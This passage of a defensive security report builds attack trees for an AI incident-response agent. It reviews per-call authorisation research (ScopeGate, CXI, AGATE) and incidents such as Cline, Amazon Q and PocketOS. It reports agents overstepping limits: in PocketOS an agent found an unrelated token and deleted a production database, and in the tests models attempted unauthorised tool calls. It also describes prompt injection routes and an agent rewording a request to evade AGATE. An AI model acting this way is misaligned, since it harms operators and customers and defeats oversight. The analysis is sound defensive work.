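The shop can't remove the configuration tool, because the agent needs it to fix incidents, but it can restrict how the agent uses it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes between allowing an agent to use a tool and authorising one call with particular values.

Suppose the configuration tool takes the name of a service and a new connection limit. A format check confirms that the limit is a whole number, so it accepts both 400 and 40,000. It also accepts a change to the payment service when the incident concerns checkout. The permission set $R$ contains only pairs of a subject and a resource, so it can't distinguish 400 from 40,000 either. Authorisation per call needs a further set, $V_{o,t}$, of the values that the operator allows for operation $o$ on target $t$. A call by subject $s$ with values $a$ goes ahead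 only if

$$(s,t) \in R \quad \text{and} \quad a \in V_{o,t}.$$

Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of three products for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three let developers choose which tools to offer the model. None checked the values the model chose for a tool call against an authorisation policy by default, so developers have to add that check themselves. The audit covered specific versions, and later ones may differ.

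Mellafe Zuvic's own check, ScopeGate, refuses a tool call unless the policy lists the tool and allows its values. It also requires any payment to be within a limit, and it can require a key that prevents the same action from running twice. An error counts as a refusal. ScopeGate allowed none of 48 prepared attacks. Another model then spent 40 rounds trying to get past it and was told the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate blocked all 29 of that model's unauthorised attempts and, in a separate test, refused none of ten harmless calls.

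An earlier version refused payments above the limit but mistakenly let through a value that wasn't a number, because checking whether such a value exceeds the limit always returns false. The corrected version specifies what is allowed, which is safer than specifying what is forbidden, and accepts a payment only if it is a number within the permitted range.

These tests used payments, where the right values are easy to list. In the main example, the policy approved a single account. The right value for the shop's connection limit is harder to specify in advance, because 400 may be right today and dangerous after a move to a smaller database. The shop can set a wide range in advance, but it needs to check current conditions to decide whether a value within that range is safe.

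The authorisation check matters more with cheaper models. In a companion test of 27 models, those suited to high-volume work attempted the unauthorised action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for flagship models.

### Keeping strangers' text out of protected fields

A permitted value can still come from the wrong source. The name of a real engineer is a valid entry in an approval field, but it doesn't show that the engineer approved the action if the agent copied it from a customer's ticket. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls this problem "authority laundering" and proposes CXI, a system that tracks where each value came from.

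An error log may correctly identify the configuration file that caused a fault, and the agent needs that file's path. The same log has no authority to fill in the approval field or choose which tool to run. CXI therefore gives every field of an action its own rule. Let $W$ be text that outsiders can write or influence and $X$ a protected field. Then

$$W \not\to X \quad \text{unless} \quad W \to D \to X,$$

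where $D$ is a value that trusted code has checked and released for that one field. A path released for the file field can't later be used to choose a tool. The agent may quote the log in a comment, but if another agent reads the comment, the text counts as untrusted again.

The diff needs different treatment because it may legitimately depend on everything the agent has read. CXI works out the diff's exact effect, including which files would change and from which version, and requires authorisation for that effect.

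In Santos-Grueiro's tests, format checks alone let an unauthorised action through in all 192 prepared cases, while CXI let none through. In another test, four commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose an unauthorised value in 85 of 400 adversarial cases. They chose no unauthorised values when their instructions explained the rules for each field.

A separate test gave agents 400 tasks in code repositories. No unauthorised action got past CXI, but the agents completed only 231 tasks safely. In 73 of the others, CXI couldn't read the model's output in the required format, and in 61 the proposed effect wasn't authorised. In the remaining 35, the action was authorised and ran but didn't complete the task. A company with similar results would need engineers to take over many incidents.

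The rules also take work to write. The policy for 24 kinds of action covered 149 fields, and an audit of the first version found 18 mistakes, nine of them serious. One type of mistake was accepting ordinary language as proof of approval. CXI can't detect such errors because it treats the policy and the approval records as correct.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Two tool calls that each look harmless can do damage together. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a runbook that tells an agent to copy a value from a local file into a public address record. Reading the file and updating the record are both routine, but if the value is a credential, outsiders can read it.

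AGATE keeps a record of what the agent has read and compares it with what later calls would send or write. Separately, it checks who authorised the action. It accepts authority from the operator's settings or from an approval event in the program that runs the agent, but never from text. In one scenario, a forged note in the agent's memory claims that the user has permanently approved certain refunds. When the operator had approved no tools in advance, AGATE blocked the refund because the agent had no real approval.

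The comparison with earlier text was less reliable. In one simulated task, AGATE refused a permanent deletion, but the agent sent a reworded request that no longer matched the recorded text, and the deletion tool ran. AGATE also refused at least one request in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, for eight refusals in total. The researchers attribute five to legitimate reuse of text and two to mistaken matches between file names. They didn't measure how many tasks failed as a result. An incident agent constantly copies log lines into tickets and reports, so the shop could expect similar interruptions.

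The study gives only a rough idea of how much AGATE helps. The tool call the researchers were watching for occurred in all 12 business scenarios on a platform where AGATE could only record actions, and in two on a platform where it could block them. One of those two calls was legitimate. The platforms also differed in other ways, so AGATE may not account for the whole difference.

### What an approval has to be tied to

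Both CXI and AGATE tie an approval to specific details, so it can't serve as general permission. Their designs and the findings on tool updates suggest six things the shop's approval record should contain.

| Detail | What could go wrong without it | Check before the change runs |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Someone without authority over checkout approves the change | Look up the approver's role in a trusted record |
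| Exact change | Somebody edits the diff after the approval | Compare the hash of the diff |
| Target | The same diff runs on a different service | Compare the service, environment and cloud account |
| Time and number of uses | An old approval permits a second change | Check the expiry time and mark the approval as used |
| State of the system | A safe change has become dangerous | Compare versions or recheck the safety conditions |
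| Code that makes the change | An updated tool does something extra | Compare the hash of the tool's code |

By default, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues let an approval last 30 minutes and cover three identical requests, so approving one restart could lead to three interruptions. AGATE reduces this risk by requiring approval again when it detects a repeated action, but the shop can simply limit each approval to one use.

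CXI and AGATE both mark an approval as used before the tool runs. If the tool then crashes, the engineer may have to approve the change again, but this is safer than letting a retry make the change twice. Santos-Grueiro tested this part of CXI with ten faults, such as repeated requests, and CXI did not accept any approval twice in those tests.

### When the system changes after the approval

The state of the system is the hardest detail to check because live systems change constantly. Suppose an engineer approves a higher connection limit at 14:00 and the commit gate is ready to apply it at 14:20. In between, a colleague might correct a comment in the configuration file, which would be harmless, or move the database to a smaller server, which would make the higher limit dangerous.

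*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different checks distinguish data changes that make an operation unsafe from harmless ones. The experiment used 16 operations in a PostgreSQL database, such as restarting a job, deleting a file and granting a role. A second program changed the data just before each operation took effect. With no check, 45.5% of all operations were unsafe.

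| Question the check asks | Harmless alterations blocked | Unsafe operations allowed, listed hazards | Unlisted hazards blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has anything in the tracked system changed? | 100% | 0% | 3 of 5 |
| Has this record changed? | 80% | 0% | 3 of 5 |
| Do the listed safety conditions still hold? | 0% | 0% | 0 of 5 |

The second check blocks every harmless edit to the record itself and ignores changes elsewhere, so the 80% rate would be different in a system whose mix of cases differed from the test's.

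The third check looks best only when its author has listed the hazard. It allowed all five operations with unlisted hazards, which included an expired approval and a file that another job had just started to use. The two cruder checks stopped three of them because those hazards involved an edit to the record. The shop could combine the approaches by refusing a change when a listed condition fails and sending it back to the engineer when the conditions hold but the record has changed.

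The expired approval was one of the three, but only because the test recorded the expiry as an edit. In real use, an approval can expire without an edit, so the gate also has to check the current time.

Two of the hazards got past every check because they involved data stored elsewhere. One was the deletion of a file that another job had started to use. Zheng and colleagues first added a search for such jobs to the conditions, but this still failed when the job and the deletion overlapped. The deletion became safe only when both programs had to take the same lock, which made one wait for the other. The typical delay rose from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

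The gate's safety also depends on where it gets its information. When it relied on the model to report which version of the record it had read, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe operations. Small models often reported the wrong version number, which sometimes matched the newly altered record. When the surrounding program tracked the version, there were no unsafe operations. In another design, a separate service checked authorisation before the write, and 9.1% of operations were unsafe because somebody could withdraw permission between the check and the write. The shop's gate should therefore recheck the approval as part of applying the change.

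After a refusal, the agent can submit the same change again. Four small models, with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, resubmitted 48% of the unsafe changes when the refusal mentioned only a new version and the model saw an out-of-date copy of the record. They resubmitted 1.6% when the refusal included the failed condition and the current value. Larger models may react differently. The results in the table don't have this limitation because they come from prepared proposals.

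### Human reviewers and policy tampering

A check that blocks harmless changes can also add work for approvers, since each refusal may lead to another request. Goel lists approval fatigue as a weakness of human review but tested no human reviewers. In the tool-update experiment, the test program confirmed calls automatically. The shop therefore needs its own trial to learn whether its engineers would miss 5% or 40% of falsified proposals, the two values in the worked example.

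The low attack rates for ScopeGate and CXI also need independent confirmation, because their designers ran the tests themselves, mostly on synthetic tasks. Nasr and colleagues broke defences that had done well in their original evaluations, although those defences mainly tried to recognise or resist hostile text. A fixed rule is harder to get around with persuasive text, but an outside tester may still find an action that the policy's author overlooked.

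Policy tampering has the weakest evidence of the three branches. Both Mellafe Zuvic and Santos-Grueiro assume that nobody has altered the policy, and Mellafe Zuvic leaves several forms of policy poisoning to future work. The closest measurement comes from Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, who tested a collection of attacks without AGATE in place. Eleven involved the defence's own rules, settings or records. Of these, three worked on both platforms, five worked on one, and the agents refused the other three on both. These counts don't give a general success rate, because some attacks were added to the collection only after they had worked at least once. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also tried to test whether AGATE protects its own files, but they checked the wrong location, so the real files remained untested.

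The shop's figure of 0.02 for policy tampering is therefore little more than a guess. In the gated tree with an independent approver, raising it to 0.20 increases the total from 0.109 to 0.161. For a team that counts every unauthorised rule change as reaching the root, the total rises from 0.121 to 0.283. Such a team can begin by trying to edit every rule, permission and policy-version setting with the agent's own credentials in an isolated copy of the system, and confirming that each attempt fails.

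## What vulnerability disclosures and incident reports show

In an experiment, researchers set up the conditions that make an attack possible. Vulnerability disclosures and incident reports cover products already in use, so they are a way to check whether the shop's tree includes what goes wrong outside a laboratory. Most of the cases below fit the tree, but several need leaves that it doesn't have yet.

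### Two flaws in Microsoft's operations agent

Azure SRE Agent, named for site reliability engineering (the work of keeping online services running), does much the same job as the shop's agent. In April 2026, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in the product, listed as CVE-2026-32173 in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. According to Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the agent's gateway did not properly verify who was connecting, so an attacker could exploit it over the network without an account or any action by a user. Microsoft credits the discovery to Yanir Tsarimi of Enclave.

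Microsoft rated the flaw's effect on confidentiality as high and its effect on integrity as none, meaning that an attacker could read information but not change anything. The catalogue's record, MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), contains the same ratings. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

The closest leaf in the shop's tree is "An outsider reaches a channel that accepts requests for the agent", under interface abuse. The path stops before the root because reading information is not an unauthorised production change. It could continue if the attacker read a working credential and then used it. Microsoft's advisory doesn't describe the exposed information, so an analyst should mark that step as only possible. Proper authentication at the gateway keeps the outsider from reaching the channel, and if secrets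 are kept out of the agent's messages, an attacker who does reach it can't read a credential there.

A second flaw in the same product, CVE-2026-62830, was published in August and was more serious for this attack tree. The agent lacked an authorisation check, so someone with a low-level account could gain greater privileges. Lutra Security's *Azure SRE Agent Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) reproduces the public record, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62830* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, has the same description and score.

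| | April flaw | August flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Failed check | Who is connecting | What that person may do |
| Access the attacker needed | None | A low-level account |
| Effect on confidentiality | High | High |
| Effect on integrity | None | High |
| Effect on availability | None | High |
| Severity out of 10 | 8.6 | 9.9 |

The August flaw resembles the leaf in which an employee asks for a change they have no right to make. The matching control is the gateway check that allows an action only if both the user and the agent are permitted to take it. The one-sentence public description doesn't specify what an attacker could have changed, so the flaw's high integrity rating is the main reason to think this path could reach the root.

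Severity scores are a poor substitute for leaf values. The April flaw scored 8.6 although it couldn't reach the root of the shop's attack tree by itself. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-32173* gave it 7.5, differing only on whether the damage extends beyond the flawed component. Neither score estimates how often attackers will use the flaw.

### A malicious release of Amazon Q

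Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers install in their editors. In July 2025, an attacker got malicious code into an official release. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, traces this to a build system token with too much access to the project's GitHub repository. The attacker used the token to add the code, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0. Users received the code, but a syntax error stopped it from running. AWS replaced the credentials and issued a clean version.

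The event belongs in two attack trees. In the tree for AWS's own systems, it is an identity compromise that reached the root when the tampered version was released, because release systems are part of production. A narrower token would have blocked the first step, and a mandatory code review before release could have blocked the second.

In a customer's tree, the closest leaf is under tool compromise, where an update replaces an approved tool. But Amazon Q is the agent itself, not a tool it calls. The shop's tree has no leaf for a tampered agent program, which could misuse every tool and credential available to it. That update leaf should cover the agent program as well as its tools.

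The attacker failed to reach the customer's root only because of their own mistake, so the analyst shouldn't credit any control with stopping the attack. A trial run in an isolated environment did best in the tests by Kan and colleagues, but it might have raised no alarm here because the broken code did nothing, though a code review could still have found it.

AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes another problem with the same family of products, disclosed in June 2026. Opening a malicious project folder could automatically run commands from its configuration files if the user agreed to trust the folder. The attack didn't require a model to process any text. The user agreed to trust the whole folder, which is much vaguer than approving a specific command.

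### From a bug report to a tampered agent

The 2026 attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent, crossed three branches of the attack tree. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account. In December 2025, Cline set up an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. Any GitHub user could file a report, and the agent could run shell commands. The sorting job had little authority over the repository, but it shared stored build files with the job that published new releases. An attacker who took control of the sorting job could use those files to reach the publishing credentials.

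Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't act until he published the report on 9 February, 39 days later. The company then removed the vulnerable jobs within half an hour and began to replace its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of software packages, and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, somebody used the exposed token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program.

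The new version also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project, on users' machines. Apart from that and the version number, the package matched the previous release. The new version stayed available for about eight hours. Rizwan describes the effect on users as low, but the attacker could have published something much worse with the same token.

The attack on Cline began with context manipulation. Anyone could file a bug report, and text in a report could be used to take over the agent that read it. The token theft came later, and the unauthorised release was the root of the attack tree. For anyone who installed the release, the path began with tool compromise. As in the *Comment and Control* experiments, context manipulation led to identity compromise, so the two branches weren't independent.

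By 17 February, Cline had closed the route through the bug reports, but the exposed token still worked. An ordered AND node represents this well, because once an attacker has completed the first step, the defender has to block a later one. After fixing a flaw of this kind, the shop should revoke every credential that the agent could have exposed and confirm that each one no longer works. Cline had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one.

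Several other controls could have stopped the attack earlier, such as denying the agent a shell and keeping the bug-sorting job's files separate from the release job's. An agent that reads strangers' text needs neither a shell nor those shared files to sort bug reports. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens. Each new release now has a cryptographic record that links it to a specific version of the source code and a specific run of the release job, and customers can check that record before they install an update.

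A month later, LiteLLM, a widely used gateway between applications and language models, had a similar problem. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), two malicious versions appeared on the Python package registry on 24 March and stayed there for about 40 minutes. Their code searched for cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. The company suspected that the attack had started in a security scanner used in its release process.

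LiteLLM's official container image protected its users without anyone having to notice the attack, because it specified exact versions of its dependencies and so never loaded the malicious packages. Other users could receive them indirectly, through an agent framework or an MCP server that accepted the latest version. For the shop, the attack would begin as tool compromise and lead to stolen cloud credentials. A commit gate wouldn't help if any of those credentials allowed direct writes to production.

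### PocketOS: a deletion without an attacker

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database), its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The founder described the event in a widely read post before the database was recovered.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane reports that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It then searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's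 interface deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

The backups for that volume disappeared with it. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a backup from three months earlier and helped the companies rebuild newer records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

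Railway later recovered the data, and the customer is running again with all of it, according to the provider's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, but Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery.

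The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway restored the data on Sunday evening but that a three-month gap remained. That gap matches the situation in Crane's earlier post, so the article's account of it may be out of date. Railway has an interest in reporting a full recovery, but it also has direct knowledge of what it restored.

The agent's reasons are less certain than its actions. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warns against taking such details at face value, since a chatbot supplied them. A model's later explanation is newly generated text, not a record of how it made the decision. The request and the token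 are better established, because both companies describe them the same way.

Each step has a place in the shop's tree, and different controls could have stopped the deletion.

| Step | Place in the tree | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found somebody else's token | Identity compromise | Keep reusable tokens off machines where agents work |
| The token could delete production data | Identity compromise | Limit each token to one environment and one kind of operation |
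| Railway carried out the request at once | Approval bypass, as a later step | Send every deletion through a commit gate |
| The backups became unavailable too | Blast radius, after the root | Keep backups elsewhere and delay their deletion |

Crane and Railway disagree about the second row. Crane complains that every Railway token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed but that the token creation process didn't make it obvious which one to pick. The narrower tokens he lists work for one workspace or one project, and a project token can be limited to one environment, which would have protected production from a staging token. But Crane wanted a token for managing domains, and a token for the production project might still have been able to delete its database, because limiting where a token works doesn't restrict which operations it can perform there.

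Railway also had something close to a propose-commit split. Its dashboard collects changes into a diff for a person to review, and it delayed volume deletions by 48 hours. The agent used an older interface that had neither protection. The shop could make the same mistake by building a commit gate but leaving an old token that bypasses it. The project's written rules against destructive commands couldn't replace those protections, because nothing outside the model enforced them.

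Railway has since extended the 48-hour undo to deletions through that interface. The undo makes recovery easier, but it doesn't prevent an unauthorised change. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer who had deleted data inside a database asked for the same kind of recovery. According to a reply, the safeguard covered the deletion of a whole volume, not of data inside a database. An agent with a database password could therefore still do damage that the undo doesn't cover.

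### Whether accidents need a seventh branch

The PocketOS incident is a reason to add a branch for harm without an attacker. Several leaves in the shop's tree begin with "An attacker", so a team that checks them one by one could easily miss an agent that picks up the wrong token by itself. The chance of an accident also rises with the number of tasks the agent does, even if nobody tries to break in. A separate branch would give the team an obvious place to record those mistakes.

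But the new branch would overlap with the others. The PocketOS incident would fall under both it and identity compromise, so the calculation would count it twice. The main controls are also the same, since a token with narrower permissions would have stopped a thief too.

The root's definition provides another argument against the branch, because every accident that reaches the root already falls under one of the six branches. Even when the other five assumptions hold, such an accident violates the sixth, that an entitled person agreed to the exact change. For example, if the agent uses its own credential to restart the wrong service, the path belongs under approval bypass.

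The better solution is to keep the six branches, replace "An attacker" with "Someone or something" where an agent could take the same step, and record the threat source for each path. Accidents belong in the analysis even without their own branch. MATRA, for example, also covers a mistaken database update.

The gated tree's main AND node requires someone or something to steer the proposal through interface abuse or context manipulation, but a model can also propose a harmful change when the request is legitimate and the evidence is sound. The team should add the leaf "The model makes a harmful proposal unprompted" as a third child of the steering node, and could rename that node "The agent makes a harmful proposal".

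Suppose this happens at least once a year with probability 0.20, another invented value. The chance of a harmful proposal becomes

$$1-(0.95)(0.70)(0.80) = 0.468.$$

With an independent approver, the root total rises only from 0.109 to 0.117, because the gate still has to fail. If the approver reads the same evidence and misses 40% of harmful proposals, it rises from 0.214 to 0.264. A gate therefore protects against honest mistakes as well as attacks, but it wouldn't have helped PocketOS unless Railway had also closed the direct route.

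Accidents and attacks can be hard to tell apart. By Crane's account, the PocketOS agent searched for a token to carry out a deletion that nobody had requested. An attack tree that assumes an outside attacker misses such behaviour, and one that treats model error as random may underestimate it, because an agent pursuing a goal can look for a way around a control.

### Why these cases don't give a rate

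Cyera, a data-security vendor, counts 188 cases like PocketOS. Cyera has a commercial interest in a large number, and any such count depends on which cases qualify. For example, all seven cases above, taking the June notice from AWS as one, would qualify as publicised problems. Four of them (Amazon Q, Cline, LiteLLM and PocketOS) would qualify as unauthorised changes to live systems, including release systems. Only PocketOS would qualify as harm without an attacker.

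Duplicate reports can also inflate a count. The AI Incident Database lists three reports under its single entry for PocketOS, so a collection that counted articles would count the same deletion three times. Before using Cyera's count of 188, the shop should check which events qualify, how Cyera removes duplicates and whether it requires evidence beyond a social-media post. Even a strict collection is more useful for finding leaves missing from the attack tree than for estimating probabilities.

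To turn a count into a rate, the team would also need to know how many times agents worked without causing harm. sanchitmehta (2026), a Microsoft employee, writes that Azure SRE Agent handles tens of thousands of incident investigations a week. Even 20,000 a week would be more than a million a year. But an investigation may involve only reading, and nobody has published how many investigations led to changes or how many of those changes were unauthorised.

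Publicly known cases are an unusual sample. BeyondMachines' *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code Compromised* reports that the Amazon Q attack gained attention after the attacker contacted journalists. PocketOS's founder wrote a dramatic post about the deletion of the company's data. Eleven days before that deletion, another Railway customer had lost a volume. In *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told that customer that deletion through the interface was immediate and permanent. The thread doesn't establish whether an agent made the deletion request, but it shows that the hazard existed before the PocketOS case.

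Publicity may also explain why none of the seven cases starts with policy tampering. Everyone who depends on a database notices when it is deleted, but a loosened rule may go unnoticed for months, so that branch's absence from such a small selection is no reason to lower its value.

Accounts of a single event can also change. AWS's first notice about Amazon Q described an attempted code modification that hadn't affected end users. Two days later, AWS acknowledged that it had distributed the malicious code, although the code couldn't run. An analyst relying on the first notice would have ended the attack path at the repository and missed the failed release control. The shop should date each case in its tree and recheck it when the company publishes a fuller account.

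A disclosed flaw may never have harmed anyone. Microsoft reported no exploitation of the April flaw in Azure SRE Agent, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded none the day after publication. CISA also judged that attackers could automate the attack, but that is a measure of how easily it could spread, not evidence that anyone had tried it. For the August flaw, the Lutra Security record lists exploit code as unproven. Each flaw justifies marking a leaf of the attack tree as possible for a product with the same weakness, but neither is enough to estimate the probability of an attack in the coming year.

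## Case studies of attack trees for LLM systems

A team securing an agent can use a checklist, such as the OWASP list or the requirements of AIUC-1. Building an attack tree takes more work, so it should lead to some decisions that a checklist would not. Published trees for a personal assistant, a healthcare system, a development assistant and seven cloud applications offer some evidence on whether it does.

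Many of the nodes in these trees came from checklists, including OWASP's, so a tree is not much of an alternative to a checklist as a source of threats. Any value it adds comes from joining listed threats into paths and showing where a control would break those paths.

### MATRA's scoring rule

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) begins with what an organisation could lose. The analyst lists the organisation's assets, then asks the people responsible how much harm would follow if each lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Each serious and feasible loss becomes the root of its own tree, with three levels below it.

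| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impact scenario | Harm to a particular asset | Customer records leave the company |
| Objective | Something that has to happen for the harm to occur | The attacker manipulates the model |
| Technique | A way to reach the objective | Indirect prompt injection |
| Vector | The technique at a specific point in the system | An instruction in a support email |

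The impact scenario is an AND node, and each objective is an OR node.

The analyst rates each vector Low, Moderate or High. For an attack, the rating combines two judgements: whether the threat source has the necessary skill, and how likely the vector is to succeed against the existing controls. If $L(v)$ is the rating of vector $v$, the likelihood of the whole scenario is

$$L = \min_{\text{objectives } o} \; \max_{v \in o} L(v).$$

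An attacker can choose the easiest vector for each objective but can't skip the hardest objective. The risk is $L$ times the impact, each scored as 1 (Low), 2 (Moderate) or 3 (High), so it ranges from 1 to 9.

Under this rule, two Moderate steps that must both succeed are together rated Moderate. This is cautious, because the chance that both succeed can't exceed the chance that the less likely one does. The rule suits a commit gate whose approver reads the same evidence as the agent. The rule for OR nodes is less cautious, since ten Moderate vectors are rated the same as one. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the method may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact, so they advise analysts to consider all the feasible vectors as well as the easiest path.

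### Three risks to a booking platform

Van hamme and colleagues applied the method to OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the tampered Cline release installed on users' machines. They imagined a developer who runs an online booking platform alone and uses OpenClaw as an assistant. The agent can run shell commands, answer customers' emails, send Telegram messages and query the production database. They identified nine impact scenarios and worked through three in detail. The scores are the researchers' judgements, because nobody attacked this system.

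| Harm | Threat source | Controls | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer records | Malicious customer | Default settings | 9 |
| | | Container sandboxing | 9 |
| | | Sandboxing, an email allow-list and output sanitisation | 3 |
| Corruption of booking records | Accident | Default settings | 6 |
| | | Read-only database role | 3 |
| Loss of the booking service | Competitor | Default settings | 9 |
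| | | Limits on database queries | 3 |

In the theft scenario, a customer hides an instruction in a support email, and the agent retrieves other customers' records and sends them out. The tree shows why running the agent in a container without network access, as a checklist might recommend, isn't enough to prevent this. The container stops shell commands from sending data out, but the agent's messaging tool runs outside it. The agent can also put data into a web address in its Telegram reply, and the chat app may then load that address automatically.

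An allow-list restricts who can receive the agent's emails, and output sanitisation removes or rewrites suspicious addresses in its replies. With both of these and the container in place, every way of getting the data out becomes Low and the risk falls to 3. The manipulation objective stays High throughout, because the agent has to read customers' emails to do its job.

The container is still necessary because without it the shell would again be an easy way out. All three controls are therefore needed, but under the scoring rule the risk stays at 9 until all of them are in place. A team that tried them one at a time and kept only those that lowered the score would reject all three.

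This is the strongest case in MATRA for drawing a tree, but much of the benefit came from the data flow diagram that the researchers drew first, which showed that the messaging tool ran outside the container. A checklist that included listing every channel through which the agent can send data might have led to the same controls.

The corruption scenario needs no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, and the agent writes a database query that leaves out the word "unpaid". The query cancels paid bookings too, customers get false notices, and the payment system tries to issue refunds. The researchers rate the chance of such a faulty query as Moderate and the chance that it would run as High. The overall likelihood is the lower of the two, Moderate. They rate the impact as High, so the risk is $2 \times 3 = 6$.

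A read-only database role makes the second step Low, so the risk falls to 3. But the agent then can't cancel any bookings, even the ones the developer wanted cancelled. The shop's incident agent would have the same problem, because it needs to change things. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest holding each change in an open database transaction until a person confirms it. This is a small propose-commit split and would suit the shop better, but they don't score it.

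The starting score of 6 depends on two scoring choices. First, the researchers rate the impact of accidental corruption as Moderate, but they score the scenario as High because malicious corruption would be worse. With a Moderate impact, the risk would start at 4 and fall to 2. Second, they cap the likelihood of an accident at the chance that the model makes the mistake. The table they use for attacks would have combined the Moderate and High likelihoods into High, for a starting risk of 9. The read-only role prevents the faulty update under any of these scores, but a team that ranks its projects by score could give the accident a very different priority depending on these choices.

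In the third scenario, a planted instruction on a web page leads the agent to run a query so large that the booking service stops. Limiting how long queries can run, rejecting those that need too many resources and capping the number of connections can prevent this. A read-only role wouldn't help, since the harmful query only reads, and the query limits wouldn't stop the mistaken cancellation. A team with "restrict the agent's database access" on its checklist could install one of these controls, tick the item and leave the other risk open.

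Van hamme and colleagues list several limits of their method. A tree contains only attacks that the analyst knows about or that the consulted catalogues list. The likelihoods come from expert judgement, though the researchers suggest test results and operating records could improve them. They have tried the method on only one agent, and a system of several agents may need extra rules for attacks that spread between them. The method also leaves out threats specific to privacy.

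### Healthcare trees and the placement of defences

The shop's defenders care about which controls exist and where each one belongs on an attack path. Two related studies from March 2026 address this for a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, reads health records and calls outside services.

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) presents separate attack trees for three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and disrupting access to them. It divides each path into preconditions, execution and final impact. For an indirect prompt injection, the precondition is that the assistant uses outside material without sanitizing it, the execution step is planting an instruction in that material, and the impact might be advice to take a dangerous drug.

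An attack tree shows when two threats depend on the same weakness. Most lists would treat indirect prompt injection and the poisoning of a medical knowledge base as separate items, but both require the assistant to accept outside material unchecked. A single control on what the assistant accepts therefore helps against both.

Nagaraja and Bahsi scored four risks under the goal of interfering with procedures, multiplying a likelihood from 1 to 5 by an impact from 1 to 5. The risks were misdiagnosis of a critical illness (20), corrupted medication advice (16), unauthorised procedures (12), and mixing one patient's information into another's session (9). They generally based the likelihood on the most feasible attack path, which for misdiagnosis was direct prompt injection. The trees contain no defences, and the researchers left validation by healthcare and security experts to later work.

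Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, added defence nodes and a different score. They used part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used standard for rating the severity of software flaws. Its exploitability score is

$$E = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI,$$

where the four factors represent the attacker's required access route, the complexity of the attack, the privileges needed and whether a user has to do something. The researchers scored each leaf by finding a known software flaw that resembled it. They took the largest child value at an OR node and the smallest at an AND node, and added the impact only at the root. That keeps the ease of an attack separate from the harm it does, so a stolen session can have the same exploitability in two trees with different impacts.

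In the researchers' prompt-injection path, an attacker first gains control of the model's input. There are five ways to do this, including hijacking a user's computer, stealing a key and being a malicious user. The easiest way and the injection step both have an exploitability of 3.89. The researchers then compared several places to put defences.

| Defences | Exploitability of the path |
|---|---|
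| None | 3.89 |
| Guardrails on the injection step | 2.22 |
| Controls on all five preconditions | 1.62 |
| Controls on both, including human approval of high-impact actions | 1.62 |

Controls on only one precondition helped little because the attacker could use another. Human approval, which Nagaraja and Bahsi placed at the highest of their four cost levels, didn't improve on the controls for the preconditions. A team working from a checklist might have paid for every control on it, but the tree suggests that some of that spending wouldn't reduce exploitability any further. Nagaraja and Bahsi still see a role for approval as a last safeguard for dangerous clinical actions.

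That saving depends on taking the smaller value at an AND node. Suppose two independent steps succeed with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. Halving the larger probability leaves the node's score at 0.1 but halves the chance that both steps succeed, from 0.02 to 0.01. A second defence can therefore be worth having even when the score doesn't change, so the table alone isn't enough reason to cancel an approval step.

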